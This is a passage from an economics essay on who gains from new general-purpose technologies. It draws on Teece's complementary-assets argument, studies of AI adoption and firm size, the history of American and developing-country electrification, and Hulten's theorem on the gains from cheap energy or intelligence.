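Teece's main example is EMI's CT scanner, which produces images of cross-sections of the body. The engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed it, and EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more complicated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed extensive training and servicing. EMI, better known for records and electronics, had no organisation to provide them. Two competitors, General Electric and Technicare, had such organisations, as well as experience selling to hospitals.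 Once they could take an EMI scanner apart, they could copy its essential features despite EMI's patents.

General Electric started taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. That year the collapse of EMI's scanner business forced the company into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries, which later sold the scanner business to General Electric.

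Teece emphasises service and sales, while Garicano and Saa-Requejo blame research costs. The two explanations are compatible but incomplete. In 1977 the US government also began to require official approval before hospitals could buy expensive equipment, which shrank the market just as competitors arrived. EMI continued to collect royalties, but Teece thinks it could have kept much more of the profit by partnering with an established supplier such as Siemens.

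Who sold the scanner mattered less to patients than to EMI's shareholders, because patients benefited from it either way. Competition between General Electric and Technicare probably helped hospitals more than an EMI monopoly would have. Given Teece's argument, the public has an interest in preventing one firm from ending up with all the complements.

The evidence on prices and switching suggests that AI models are becoming easier to substitute for one another. By Teece's reasoning, more of the profit should then go to firms that own what a model needs to be useful, such as customer records or the software people already work in. Many of those firms are large, and several also develop models.

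### The advantage of large firms

Large firms can spread the fixed cost of complementary investments over more output, as in Firooz and colleagues' model of AI adoption. Suppose that a firm spends $1 million to connect an AI model to its records and redesign the work around it, and that this cuts its annual costs by 2 per cent. A firm with costs of $500 million a year saves $10 million a year and recovers its investment in about five weeks. A firm with costs of $2 million a year saves $40,000 a year and needs 25 years to recover it.

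Size may also help because a larger firm has more kinds of work to coordinate, so a technology that makes coordination easier is worth more to it. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, tested this with detailed data on French firms and found that firms use information technology more intensively as they grow. In their model, the falling price of the technology explains much of the change in French industrial concentration. In an earlier version of the paper, Lashkari and colleagues estimated that the falling price accounted for about half of the increase in concentration since 1990.

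Studies using other data support this. James Bessen linked rising concentration in US industries to the use of software that firms develop for themselves, which rivals cannot buy. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang used US Census Bureau data in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* and found that firms grew larger as they used more information technology, and that the technology was probably the cause. Sales grew more than employment. Dhyne, Konings and colleagues estimate in *The Return on Information Technology* that an extra euro spent on information technology raised a firm's value added by €1.38 on average, and by more in larger firms.

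The public can still benefit when large firms use computers better, because buyers gain if those firms expand and charge less than the rivals they replace. The public may lose later if the large firms' lead discourages challengers. De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, builds a model of this process and fits it to French and US data. Software raises a firm's fixed costs but makes each additional unit cheaper to produce. For example, software might cut an established firm's unit cost from 10 to 6. A newcomer whose product costs 10 to make but is worth 2 more to buyers then cannot win customers, because the established firm can still profit at a price below 8. Knowing this, the newcomer may never start. In De Ridder's model, productivity grows faster at first, as firms adopt software, and then more slowly, because fewer new firms enter.

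AI seems to have followed the same pattern at first. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) used employees' résumés to estimate US firms' investment in AI. The firms that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly by introducing new products. According to the summary of these findings in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026), larger firms received most of the gains, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. Northwest Education's *Investing in AI Boosts Firm Growth* lists Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and UnitedHealth among the companies that benefited.

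Growth through new products is better for buyers than growth through higher prices, and Babina and colleagues found that the growing firms also hired more people. But their method uses résumés to identify firms that employ AI specialists, and these are mostly firms that build their own systems. It misses a shop with five employees that pays for a chatbot.

A survey by the accounting firm PwC seems to show even greater inequality, but the result may reflect differences in company size. Caixin Global's *AI Boom Raises Fears of Uneven Economic Gains* (2026) reports that among more than 1,200 companies using AI, one-fifth received nearly three-quarters of the economic value. In most groups of companies, the largest fifth account for far more than a fifth of sales. If the leading fifth in this survey already had three-quarters of the sales, AI would have left the companies' relative positions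 unchanged.

### Complements supplied ready-made

Small firms would be at less of a disadvantage if they could rent the complements instead of building them. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*. In 2024 a leading Chinese e-commerce platform added generative AI to the software that sellers use to run their online shops. The platform paid for the models, combined each seller's data with information from the whole marketplace, and offered the tools to all sellers. The tools write product titles, edit pictures and videos, compare a shop with its competitors, suggest what to stock and help answer customers. Sellers get the first month free and then pay 99 yuan a month, about $14.

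The economists had the platform's records from October 2023 to July 2025, which covered which sellers used the tools, for what purpose and how much they sold. They matched sellers who adopted the tools with similar sellers who did not, and compared how the two groups' sales changed. Among firms that sold less than 5 million yuan a year, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 per cent. Nearly all of this came from a 47.0 per cent increase in the number of orders. The smallest firms gained most in proportion to their size.

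Sellers who are about to expand for other reasons may be more likely to try new tools, and matching cannot remove every difference of this kind. Barwick and colleagues therefore used a second statistical method to address this, and it confirmed the result. They also found that adopters spent less staff time on each order, updated their products more often and gave buyers more information. The shops that gained most previously had high costs relative to their sales, or sold goods whose demand was hard to predict.

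Barwick and colleagues conclude that the tools enlarged the market. The total gain would have been small if adopters had only taken customers from other sellers. In product categories where buyers and sellers had known least about each other, existing firms sold more, and more new firms and products entered the market. Some of the extra sales may still have replaced sales at shops outside the platform.

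The smallest firms' sales grew by a larger percentage, but these firms did not necessarily catch up. At illustrative growth rates of 60 per cent for a firm selling 100,000 yuan a year and 30 per cent for one selling 4 million, the first would add 60,000 yuan in sales and the second 1.2 million. Higher sales also may not mean higher profits, especially if sellers use the tools to compete harder with each other, in which case more of the benefit would go to shoppers.

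Small firms do not always gain more from the same tool. Barwick and colleagues cite a study by Otis and co-authors in which an AI business assistant helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and harmed those who were doing badly. Both groups received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. The assistant left entrepreneurs to decide what to do, which required good judgement that the struggling ones lacked. The Chinese platform's tools relied less on the user's judgement because they did much of the work themselves.

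The sellers' gains also don't show how much the platform captured. A firm that sold 100,000 yuan a month before adopting the tools would sell about 52,000 more afterwards, and the 99-yuan fee for the tools is 0.2 per cent of that increase. But many platforms also take a commission on sales. At an illustrative rate of 5 per cent, the platform would receive another 2,600 yuan a month from this seller, 26 times the fee. It could raise either charge once sellers depended on the tools.

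In Teece's terms, the platform owns a specialised complement that nobody else can supply, because only it has data on the whole marketplace. A seller who left would lose the tools as well as the customers. Sharing the complements can narrow the gap between large and small users of AI while strengthening the large firm that provides those complements. Whether small firms keep their gains probably depends on whether rival platforms offer similar tools.

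### How many firms use AI, and how much

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69 per cent of firms were using AI. The US Census Bureau finds that only about a quarter of US businesses use it.

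Part of the difference comes from which firms the surveys count. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI, whereas most businesses in a census are very small. An economy might have 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 20 per cent of the small firms and 80 per cent of the large ones use AI, then 26 per cent of all firms use it, but those firms employ 75 per cent of workers. A survey that includes many large firms, or gives them more weight, will produce a much higher figure than one that counts every firm equally.

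Estimates of adoption also depend on how the question is worded. The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the previous two weeks, which leaves out occasional users. A respondent may also say no to a general question about artificial intelligence but yes to one about software that drafts text. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. They attribute this to differences in sample size and make-up, the questions asked, and respondents' incentives to answer carefully.

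Their evidence on how much firms use AI is more informative about the public's gain. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 per cent reported no effect on sales per employee. Baily and colleagues cite a similar 2025 finding by the consulting firm McKinsey that 80 per cent of the firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their profits.

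Many of these firms may be like the mill at Taftville, which used a new motor to turn its old shafts. The most common use of AI in the executives' survey was generating text, which a firm can do without changing anything else. But the results would look much the same if AI had little to offer most businesses. They also describe the years up to early 2026, and AI has become considerably more capable since.

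The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent, increase output by 0.8 per cent and reduce employment by 0.7 per cent. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 per cent. The average productivity forecast amounts to a little less than half a per cent a year, which would be a substantial improvement for countries where productivity has long grown slowly, but far from the transformation of the 1920s. Executives know their own firms well, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in three years.

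### Differences between countries

Rich and poor countries show the same contrast between having a technology and using it intensively. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri followed the spread of major technologies over two centuries. They found that the delay between a technology's arrival in rich countries and its arrival in poor ones is much shorter now than it was in the nineteenth century. But the gap in how intensively the two groups use a technology after it arrives has widened.

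The later arrival of new technologies in poorer countries explains a significant part of the widening income gap between countries in the nineteenth century. Comin and Mestieri attribute the widening in the twentieth century to poorer countries using technologies less intensively. For example, two countries may both have had electricity for decades, while only one has it in most of its factories and homes.

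AI reaches people faster than any of these earlier technologies did, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a chatbot the day it is released. But their history gives little reason to expect intensive use to spread as quickly. A clinic that keeps patient records on paper, or loses power every afternoon, can gain only a little from a model that reads records, even if the model is free.

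## Networks and access: what electrification did for the public

Large private companies brought electricity to most American cities and towns. By 1930 most families there had it, but about nine in ten farm families did not. The history shows that people can gain from a technology that a few large firms supply, but that those the firms consider unprofitable to serve can be left without it.

### Large utilities in American cities

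Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station began supplying part of lower Manhattan in 1882. It produced direct current, which was too expensive to send far, so the station had to be close to its customers. With alternating current, engineers could raise the voltage to send power long distances and lower it again at the other end, so much larger stations could serve much wider areas.

Samuel Insull, who had been Edison's secretary, took over a small Chicago electricity company in 1892 and built his business on the fact that a power station costs almost as much to own when it is idle as when it is busy. Suppose a station costs 2,400 a day to own, before fuel, and can supply 100 units an hour. If it serves only homes, which use 100 units an hour for four hours each evening, it sells 400 units a day and must recover 6 on each. If factories also use 100 units an hour for eight hours during the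 day, it sells 1,200 units and must recover only 2 on each.

Insull therefore offered low rates to streetcar companies and factories, bought out his local rivals and installed ever larger generators. Low rates attracted customers, and the added demand lowered the cost of each unit of electricity, which made further rate cuts profitable. In this situation, even a monopolist can gain by cutting prices, although it has no reason to cut them all the way to cost.

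Competition between networks would have wasted money. If wires for 1,000 homes cost $20,000 a year, one company needs $20 from each home. If two companies each build wires to all 1,000 homes and split the customers evenly, each needs $40 per customer. In 1898 Insull proposed that states protect utilities from competition and regulate their prices. Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions this power in 1907, and most other states followed. As Knowledge Problem's *Would Thomas Edison Recognize Today's Grid?* explains, utilities received exclusive territories and rates that covered their costs, and in return accepted public oversight and an obligation to serve.

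A commission tries to allow a normal return on capital but no rent, which is hard to get right. If the commission sets the return too high, the utility can increase its rent by building more than its customers need.

The US Census Bureau's historical statistics show what households paid and how much they used.

| Year | Average price per kilowatt-hour | Average use per home with electricity | Average yearly bill |
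|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 7.45 cents | 339 kWh | $25 |
| 1930 | 6.03 cents | 547 kWh | $33 |
| 1940 | 3.84 cents | 952 kWh | $37 |

The price of electricity fell by 19 per cent in the 1920s, but consumer prices in general fell by about 17 per cent, so electricity became only slightly cheaper relative to other goods. In the 1930s its price fell by 36 per cent, more than twice as much as other prices. Part of each fall occurred because utilities charged less for additional units, so a family that bought more electricity paid a lower average price even if rates stayed the same.

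Connections spread much faster than prices fell. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) reports that the share of non-farm households with electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1900 to 85 per cent in 1930. Private utilities made most of these connections while earning a profit.

### The holding companies and the 1935 Act

State commissions could regulate the company that sold electricity in their state, but they had little power over an out-of-state holding company that owned it. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry.

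Their owners needed little money to control a utility. Suppose a utility has assets of 1,000, funded by 800 in bonds and non-voting shares and 200 in voting shares. A holding company can control it by buying just over half the voting shares, for about 100. If the holding company raises 80 of that 100 from its own bonds and non-voting shares and the other 20 from voting shares, about 10 is enough to control the holding company. Adding another holding company on top, financed the same way, reduces the sum to about 1.

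Holding companies helped small utilities borrow money and hire good engineers. But they also sold services to the utilities they controlled, sometimes at inflated prices. The utilities reported these fees as costs and recovered them from customers, so a holding company could collect profits that the state commission would not have allowed the utilities to earn. The structure was also fragile, because the company at the top had so little equity that a modest fall in the utilities' income could make its shares worthless. Insull's group collapsed in 1932, with heavy losses for small investors.

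The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required these companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), limited most of them to a single connected regional system, and banned structures with many layers of companies. The SEC carried out most of the breakups in the 1940s, so the Act cannot explain much of the fall in prices during the 1930s. The Act was aimed at the rent that owners could collect beyond the reach of state commissions. It left local monopolies in place, which preserved the savings from large stations and shared wires.

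### The farms that the utilities left out

*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that only 3.2 per cent of American farms had electricity in 1925 and 10 per cent in 1930. The main obstacle was distance. Lewis and Severnini quote a 1925 trade publication's estimate that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only three in a rural area. A mile of rural line cost about $2,000 at the time, which works out to $20 per customer if 100 customers shared it and $667 if three did.

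The utilities had some evidence that farms would lose them money. In one trial in the 1920s, their trade association supervised the building of lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. But in another trial, between 1923 and 1928, eight Minnesota farms used 50 per cent more electricity than the organisers had predicted, which suggested that utilities were underestimating demand.

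President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) by executive order in May 1935, and Congress made it permanent a year later, as Technology's Stories' *Meet Mr. Kilowatt* recounts. The REA made 25-year loans for rural lines at about 3 per cent interest, when similar loans usually cost 6 per cent. Many private utilities did not apply because they expected to lose money at the low rates the REA required. About 90 per cent of the money went to non-profit cooperatives owned by their customers. Some utilities tried to stop the cooperatives from forming by sending people to farmers' meetings to warn about the debts, although a farmer risked only a $5 membership fee.

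REA engineers doubled the distance between poles and removed bulky hardware, which cut the cost of a line from $2,000 to $850 a mile. A typical project had 250 miles of line and 800 customers, or 3.2 customers per mile. At the old cost and a 6 per cent interest rate, repaying the line over 25 years would have cost each customer about $49 a year. The new design reduced this to about $21, and the 3 per cent loan reduced it to about $15. The design therefore saved customers much more than the lower interest rate did.

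Lines financed by the REA had connected more than 956,000 farms by 1940, more than doubling the number with electricity. By 1950, over 90 per cent of farms had electricity. Given the risk that lenders expected when the REA made its loans, the low interest rate was worth 18 to 26 per cent of the amount lent. But borrowers repaid nearly all the loans, and the final cost to taxpayers was low.

The federal government also produced and sold power itself through the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress created in 1933. The TVA's standard household rate started at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, when the national average was more than 5 cents. Cheap federal financing and lower taxes explain part of the difference, so the gap overstates the excess profits of private utilities.

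The cooperatives built very few power stations and relied on large producers, buying most of their electricity wholesale. These purchases made up about three-quarters of their spending. Farmers benefited from the low costs of large stations once the cooperatives had built the last few miles of line. The private companies had produced electricity efficiently, but they had misjudged how cheaply they could reach farms and how much electricity farmers would use.

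### What farm families gained

Lewis and Severnini estimated the effects on farms by comparing changes in rural counties that gained a closer power plant with changes in similar counties in the same state. They used more than 600 large plants that opened between 1930 and 1960. Companies chose the sites mainly for fuel, water and access to cities, and rural customers used less than a tenth of the output. Whether a plant opened nearby was therefore largely a matter of luck for farmers, but a closer plant made connecting farms to the grid cheaper and more likely.

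Farm employment and the value of farmland and houses rose in counties that gained better access to electricity, but local incomes hardly changed. Lewis and Severnini calculate from the rise in land values that a typical farm would have given up 24 per cent of its annual income to have electricity. They attribute about 60 per cent of the benefit to better living conditions and the rest to more productive farming. A washing machine saved about nine hours a week, and an electric pump saved a typical household from walking a mile a day to fetch water.

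The 24 per cent figure depends on a large extrapolation. In their estimates, a power plant ten miles closer raised the share of farms with electricity by only about a third of a percentage point and land values by about 0.45 per cent. To find the value of connecting every farm, they had to scale up the effect on land nearly 300 times. If a nearby plant even slightly raised land values in any other way, the result would be much too high.

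Rural lines would probably have been worth building even if the benefit was much smaller than estimated. In 1990 dollars, Lewis and Severnini put the benefit at $2,400 a year per farm and the cost of a line under the Rural Electrification Administration at less than $7,200 a mile. If the true benefit were only a tenth as large, four farms on a mile of line would together gain $960 a year, a return of at least 13 per cent before maintenance.

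Rising land values also affected who gained. Tenants ran about two in five American farms in the 1930s, and a landlord could charge more rent for a farm with electricity. Landlords who did so captured part of the benefit because they owned a scarce input, land, even though the cooperative supplying the electricity made no profit.

Kitchens and Fishback studied REA loans in 1,377 mostly rural counties. They compared how counties that received different amounts per farm changed over the 1930s, allowing for distance from the existing grid and for other federal programmes. The average loan, $77 per farm in 1967 dollars, raised the value of output per farm by about 5.4 per cent. In the counties that received loans, output per farm fell by 5 per cent between 1929 and 1939, so without the loans the fall might have been twice as large. To check whether the loans had simply gone to counties already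 doing better, they looked for the same pattern in the 1920s and did not find it. The effects outside farming were small.

Some of the most important gains were in health and do not appear in output or land values. Lewis (2018), in *Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States, 1930–1960*, found that electricity substantially reduced infant mortality in rural areas. It could account for 15 to 19 per cent of the decline over those three decades.

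Early access also had lasting effects. By 2000, counties that gained most of their access in the 1930s had 15 per cent more people and 18 per cent more jobs than similar counties that gained it in the 1940s and 1950s. Some of those people and jobs would otherwise have been in other counties, so the national gain was smaller than these differences suggest.

### Connecting households in Kenya and India

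The American results cannot show what a connection does for a much poorer household today. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) reports an experiment that tested this in 150 rural communities in western Kenya. The grid had already reached these communities, but about 95 per cent of households were not connected. A connection usually cost $398. The economists chose 75 communities at random and gave households there eight weeks to accept a connection at one of three lower prices.

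| Price of a connection | Households that took it |
|---|---|
| $398 | 1.3% |
| $284 | 7.1% |
| $171 | 23.7% |
| Free | About 95% |

The area under this demand curve implies that a connection was worth about $147 to the average household. Supplying one cost $1,226 on average in the experiment, but would have cost about $739 if everybody in a community had joined, because neighbours share poles and wires. Connecting a whole community would therefore have cost about $62,600 and been worth about $12,400 to its households.

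Poor families may value electricity but be unable to raise $171 in eight weeks. When Lee and colleagues asked households what they would pay without a deadline, the answers implied an average value of about $447, three times as much but still well below the cost. People also tend to overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical.

The economists surveyed the households about 16 and 32 months after connection. They found no meaningful effect on assets, spending, health or children's test scores. People worked somewhat longer hours and reported greater life satisfaction, but only the effect on life satisfaction remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. An index of the main economic outcomes rose by 0.02 standard deviations, give or take about 0.12. That rules out a large average improvement over this period but not a small one.

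Newly connected households used very little electricity, about 11 kilowatt-hours a month by the second survey. Lee and colleagues calculate that a connection used at that level is worth between $98 and $293 over its lifetime, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. At 190 kilowatt-hours a month, the average in Nairobi, it would be worth at least $1,857, well above the cost.

India's programme was far larger and aimed to supply businesses and public buildings as well as homes. Starting in 2005, it reached more than 400,000 villages. Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, used a rule that initially excluded villages whose neighbourhoods all had fewer than 300 people. Villages just above and just below the limit should be alike in most other ways, so any difference between them is probably an effect of the programme. To study larger villages, the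 economists compared districts funded in the first wave with those funded later or not at all.

After three to five years, the programme had clearly increased the use of electricity but had changed living standards little. Burlig and Preonas then estimated the benefits of fully electrifying a village over 20 years and compared them with the cost. The return was 0 per cent a year for a village of 300 people, 13 per cent for one of 1,000 and 33 per cent for one of 2,000. Public projects normally need a return of 10 to 12 per cent, so electrification was worthwhile in large villages but not in the smallest. However, the estimate for large villages is so imprecise that it does not rule out even a tripling of spending per person from full electrification.

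### Studies that found larger gains

In *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, Dinkelman (2010) found a much stronger effect in South Africa, where the national utility connected two million homes between the end of apartheid and 2001. The study covered rural communities in KwaZulu-Natal province. The utility tended to connect flatter communities first because power lines cost more to build on steep land. If steepness did not affect jobs in any other way, it could be used to isolate the effect of electricity.

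By this estimate, electricity raised the share of women in work by 9.5 percentage points within five years, more than doubling it from about 7 per cent. Before the programme, most of these households cooked with wood, and across the country people who collected wood, mainly women, spent about two working days a week on it. In communities that received electricity, the share of households that cooked with it nearly tripled. Dinkelman infers that women gained time for paid work and new ways to earn money at home, such as preparing food for sale. But women's wages seem to have fallen, which suggests more women were competing for the available work.

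Bensch, Gotz and Peters cast doubt on the method in *Effects of rural electrification on employment*. They found that steepness was related to employment even in areas without electricity, so it must have affected jobs in some other way. Roads are one possibility, since they also cost more to build on steep land.

*Development Effects of Electrification* (Lipscomb, Mobarak and Barham, 2013) studied the growth of Brazil's national grid between 1960 and 2000 and reported large gains. To separate the effect of electricity from the government's choice of places to favour, it simulated how the grid would have spread if planners had considered only geography and cost. *Comment on "Development Effects of Electrification"* (Ankel-Peters, Bensch and Vance, 2026) ran the simulation repeatedly and found that it usually predicted the real grid too weakly to be useful. With coding errors removed, the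 main effects were no longer statistically significant in most runs. Electrification may still have transformed Brazil, but the 2013 study is no longer good evidence that it did.

### Why a connection helps some places more than others

Some of the disagreement therefore comes from methods, and the studies that find the largest effects use the weaker methods. But real differences between places remain.

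The American counties were still pulling ahead decades after connection, while the Kenyan study lasted less than three years, so time might explain the difference in results. Masselus and colleagues (2024) tested this by following communities in Rwanda from 2013 to 2022, and found little change after nearly a decade. Households used about as little electricity at the end as at the start, mostly for lighting and charging phones. Only 23 per cent owned any appliance besides lamps, phones and radios, and few new businesses had appeared.

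Income and appliances explain more. In *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (2019), Lee and colleagues point out that American income per person in 1935 was roughly eight times as high as in Kenya or India when those countries began their programmes. American families could also get government-backed loans for wiring and appliances. By 1940 the average American home with electricity used about 79 kilowatt-hours a month, seven times as much as newly connected Kenyan homes. Even the 1920 American average of 28 was higher than the Kenyan figure.

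The Kenyan data fit this pattern. Households willing to pay for a connection went on to buy more kinds of appliances and seemed more likely to find work or start a business than those that would accept one only if it was free. The first group had also earned about twice as much before the experiment. The groups are small, so Lee and colleagues treat this comparison as suggestive.

Business use of electricity probably explains why village size mattered in India. Burlig and Preonas found signs that firms grew only in the larger villages, which have more customers and workers for a new mill or workshop. Lee and colleagues also cite a study by Fetter and Usmani of Indian villages that received electricity during a boom in the price of guar, a local crop. Non-farm employment rose more there than in other villages the programme reached.

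A connection is also worth less when the power often fails. The average Indian village with a commercial supply had power for less than 11 hours a day, too little to keep food cold or run a workshop on normal hours. In Nigeria nearly 60 per cent of people had a connection in 2016, but the supply was so poor that most had to rely on small diesel generators.

Private companies would have had little reason to serve most of these places, since the customers could not pay the cost. The American farms were different because they had enough income and credit to use the power and lacked only a cheap line. A public programme could therefore create a large gain there by supplying that line, whereas rural Kenya lacked several of the things people need to benefit from electricity.

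### Who pays for the network now

American utilities again have large new customers, this time data centres. By Insull's reasoning, a big customer can lower everybody's bills, but only if it uses idle capacity or if new capacity is cheap.

In the earlier example, a station that costs 2,400 a day sells 1,200 units to homes and factories at 2 each. A data centre now needs 50 units an hour, day and night. The station is already full in the daytime and evening, so the utility must expand its capacity by half. If the new capacity costs 1,200 a day, the same rate as the old station's, the total is 3,600 for 2,400 units and the average price falls to 1.5. If equipment is scarce and the new capacity costs 3,600 a day, the average price rises to 2.5, and families pay a quarter more for electricity because of a data centre they may never use. If the data centre then closes, the remaining customers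 must pay 5 per unit to cover the full cost.

In 2025 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that electricity prices had generally risen less in the US states where demand had grown fastest since 2019, because more customers shared the fixed costs. In North Dakota demand grew by nearly 40 per cent, partly because of data centres, and the inflation-adjusted price fell.

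Those figures end in 2024. In June 2025 much higher charges took effect in PJM, the wholesale market that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand is highest, and an auction sets the price. That price rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt per day, raising the yearly cost from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that cost to existing and expected data centres. Changes to the auction rules and the closure of old power stations also contributed.

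Most of this money did not pay for new equipment. Every station that wins a place in the auction receives the same price, so a shortage raises income even for stations built decades ago. Much of the increase is therefore rent for the owners of existing stations, and households pay part of it through their bills. High prices can attract new stations that eventually bring the price down, but these take years to build and connect.

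Regulators can make data centres pay more of the cost. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission required large new data centres in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers from paying for lines and substations that a data centre requests and then abandons, but not from higher prices in the regional auction, which depend on demand across all 13 states.

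## Why cheap energy or cheap intelligence may raise living standards only a little

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He was probably thinking of nuclear fission, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, and a few days later he compared the future price of power to the price of water. The electricity industry disliked the phrase. The president of Cleveland's electricity company called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adapted the phrase in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, writing that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp".

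The Cleveland objection applies to the promises of both cheap energy and cheap intelligence. People want light, transport or medical care, which all require inputs besides energy or intelligence. If one input becomes free, buyers must still pay for the rest.

### Free generation and the electricity bill

An electricity bill covers generating power, moving it along high-voltage transmission lines and distributing it through local wires. *The Economic Impacts of Clean Power* (Arkolakis and Walsh, 2024) cites a national breakdown in which generation is 62 per cent of the average US price. Households pay more for delivery than factories do. In 2025 households paid 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity and industrial customers paid 8.62 cents, which is close to the wholesale price, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices*.

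*Electricity Prices in New Jersey*, *Electricity Prices in Maine* and *Electricity Prices in Massachusetts*, all from the think tank Third Way, each break down a typical 2026 household bill at one utility in the state. The last column shows how much of a $100 bill would remain if generation cost nothing and the other charges stayed the same.

| Customers | Generation | Transmission | Distribution | Other | $100 bill with free generation |
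|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US customers | 62% | 12% | 26% | – | $38 |
| Households, New Jersey | 49% | 24% | 22% | 5% | $51 |
| Households, Maine | 43% | 18% | 35% | 4% | $57 |
| Households, Massachusetts | 48% | 14% | 16% | 22% | $52 |

Electricity is expensive in all three states, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Strauss could still have been right that electricity would not be metered. Local wires cost about the same regardless of how much power flows through them, so a utility with free generation might charge every home a flat monthly fee, as internet providers do. The fee would have to rise if unmetered customers used so much power at busy times that the utility needed thicker wires.

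Delivering electricity is also getting more expensive. Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026), in *Electric Utility Distribution Costs*, found that distribution by investor-owned utilities cost a third of a cent more per kilowatt-hour in 2024 than in 2014, after inflation. Utilities were replacing old equipment and protecting lines against storms and fires, and the price of transformers and other equipment rose much faster than inflation.

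US households have gained little from cheaper ways of generating power. Since the mid-2000s, shale drilling has cut US natural gas prices by half or more, and wind turbines and solar panels have become much cheaper. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2025) shows that the average household price, adjusted for inflation, was 17.14 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2007 and 17.97 cents in 2025. Households might have paid more without the cheaper gas and solar panels.

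### An input's share of costs

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. In 1978 Charles Hulten, the economist who also checked Nordhaus's figures on real wages, proved a result now known as Hulten's theorem. For a small improvement in one input,

percentage gain in output ≈ the input's share of costs × percentage improvement in the input.

Suppose a bakery spends 100 a day, of which 6 goes on energy and 94 on flour, wages and ovens. If energy becomes 10 per cent cheaper, the bakery saves 0.6 per cent of its costs. It might also buy a different oven to take advantage of the lower price, but when the price change is small this adds almost nothing to the saving, because the bakery was already using energy up to the point where a little more was worth only what it cost.

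The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which prices reflect costs. In the theorem's exact form, the share is an industry's total sales, including sales to other firms, divided by GDP.

Americans spend a small share of GDP on energy. Pielke (2026), in *The Shrinking Economic Weight of Energy*, calculates that in 2024 they spent about 1.9 per cent of GDP on electricity and another 1.9 per cent directly on petrol, natural gas and coal. The second figure excludes diesel and jet fuel, and the two figures probably double-count some of the fuel burned in power stations. The examples below use an illustrative share of 6 per cent, roughly what Americans spent during the energy crises of the 1970s. Using this higher share favours the case for cheap energy.

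### Large changes in price

When an input becomes much cheaper, firms change how they produce, and the input's share of costs changes as well. A standard formula allows for this:

unit cost = (*s* × *p*^(1−σ) + 1 − *s*)^(1/(1−σ)).

Here *s* is the input's original share of costs, and *p* is its new price as a fraction of the old one. The original unit cost is set to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can use the cheaper input in place of others. If σ is 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of energy leads firms to use about 5 per cent more energy for each unit of other inputs. If σ is zero, they cannot substitute at all.

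When σ is 0.5, the exponents are ½ and 2. Suppose energy's share is 6 per cent and its price halves. The square root of 0.5 is 0.707, so the expression in brackets is 0.06 × 0.707 + 0.94, or 0.982. Squaring this gives a unit cost of 0.965. The same resources therefore produce 1/0.965 times as much, a gain of 3.6 per cent.

If energy is free, the unit cost falls to 0.94 squared, or 0.884, of its original level, and output rises by 13 per cent. About 6 points of the 11.6 per cent saving come from no longer paying for energy. The rest comes from using more energy in order to spend less on other inputs, for example by replacing a well-insulated oven with a cheaper, less insulated one.

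| Gain in output when the input's price is | Halved | Cut by 90% | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share 6%, σ = 0.5 | 3.6% | 8.7% | 13% |
| Share 6%, σ = 1 | 4.2% | 15% | No limit |
| Share 6%, σ = 2 | 6% | 54% | No limit |
| Share 30%, σ = 0.5 | 20% | 58% | 104% |
| Share 30%, σ = 1 | 23% | 100% | No limit |
| Share 30%, σ = 2 | 30% | 270% | No limit |

The 30 per cent share is also illustrative and stands for an input such as cognitive work, on which the economy spends far more than on energy. Making this input free doubles output, even when other inputs remain a bottleneck. If σ is 1 or more, firms can replace the other inputs so easily that they are not a bottleneck, and output grows without limit as this input's price approaches zero.

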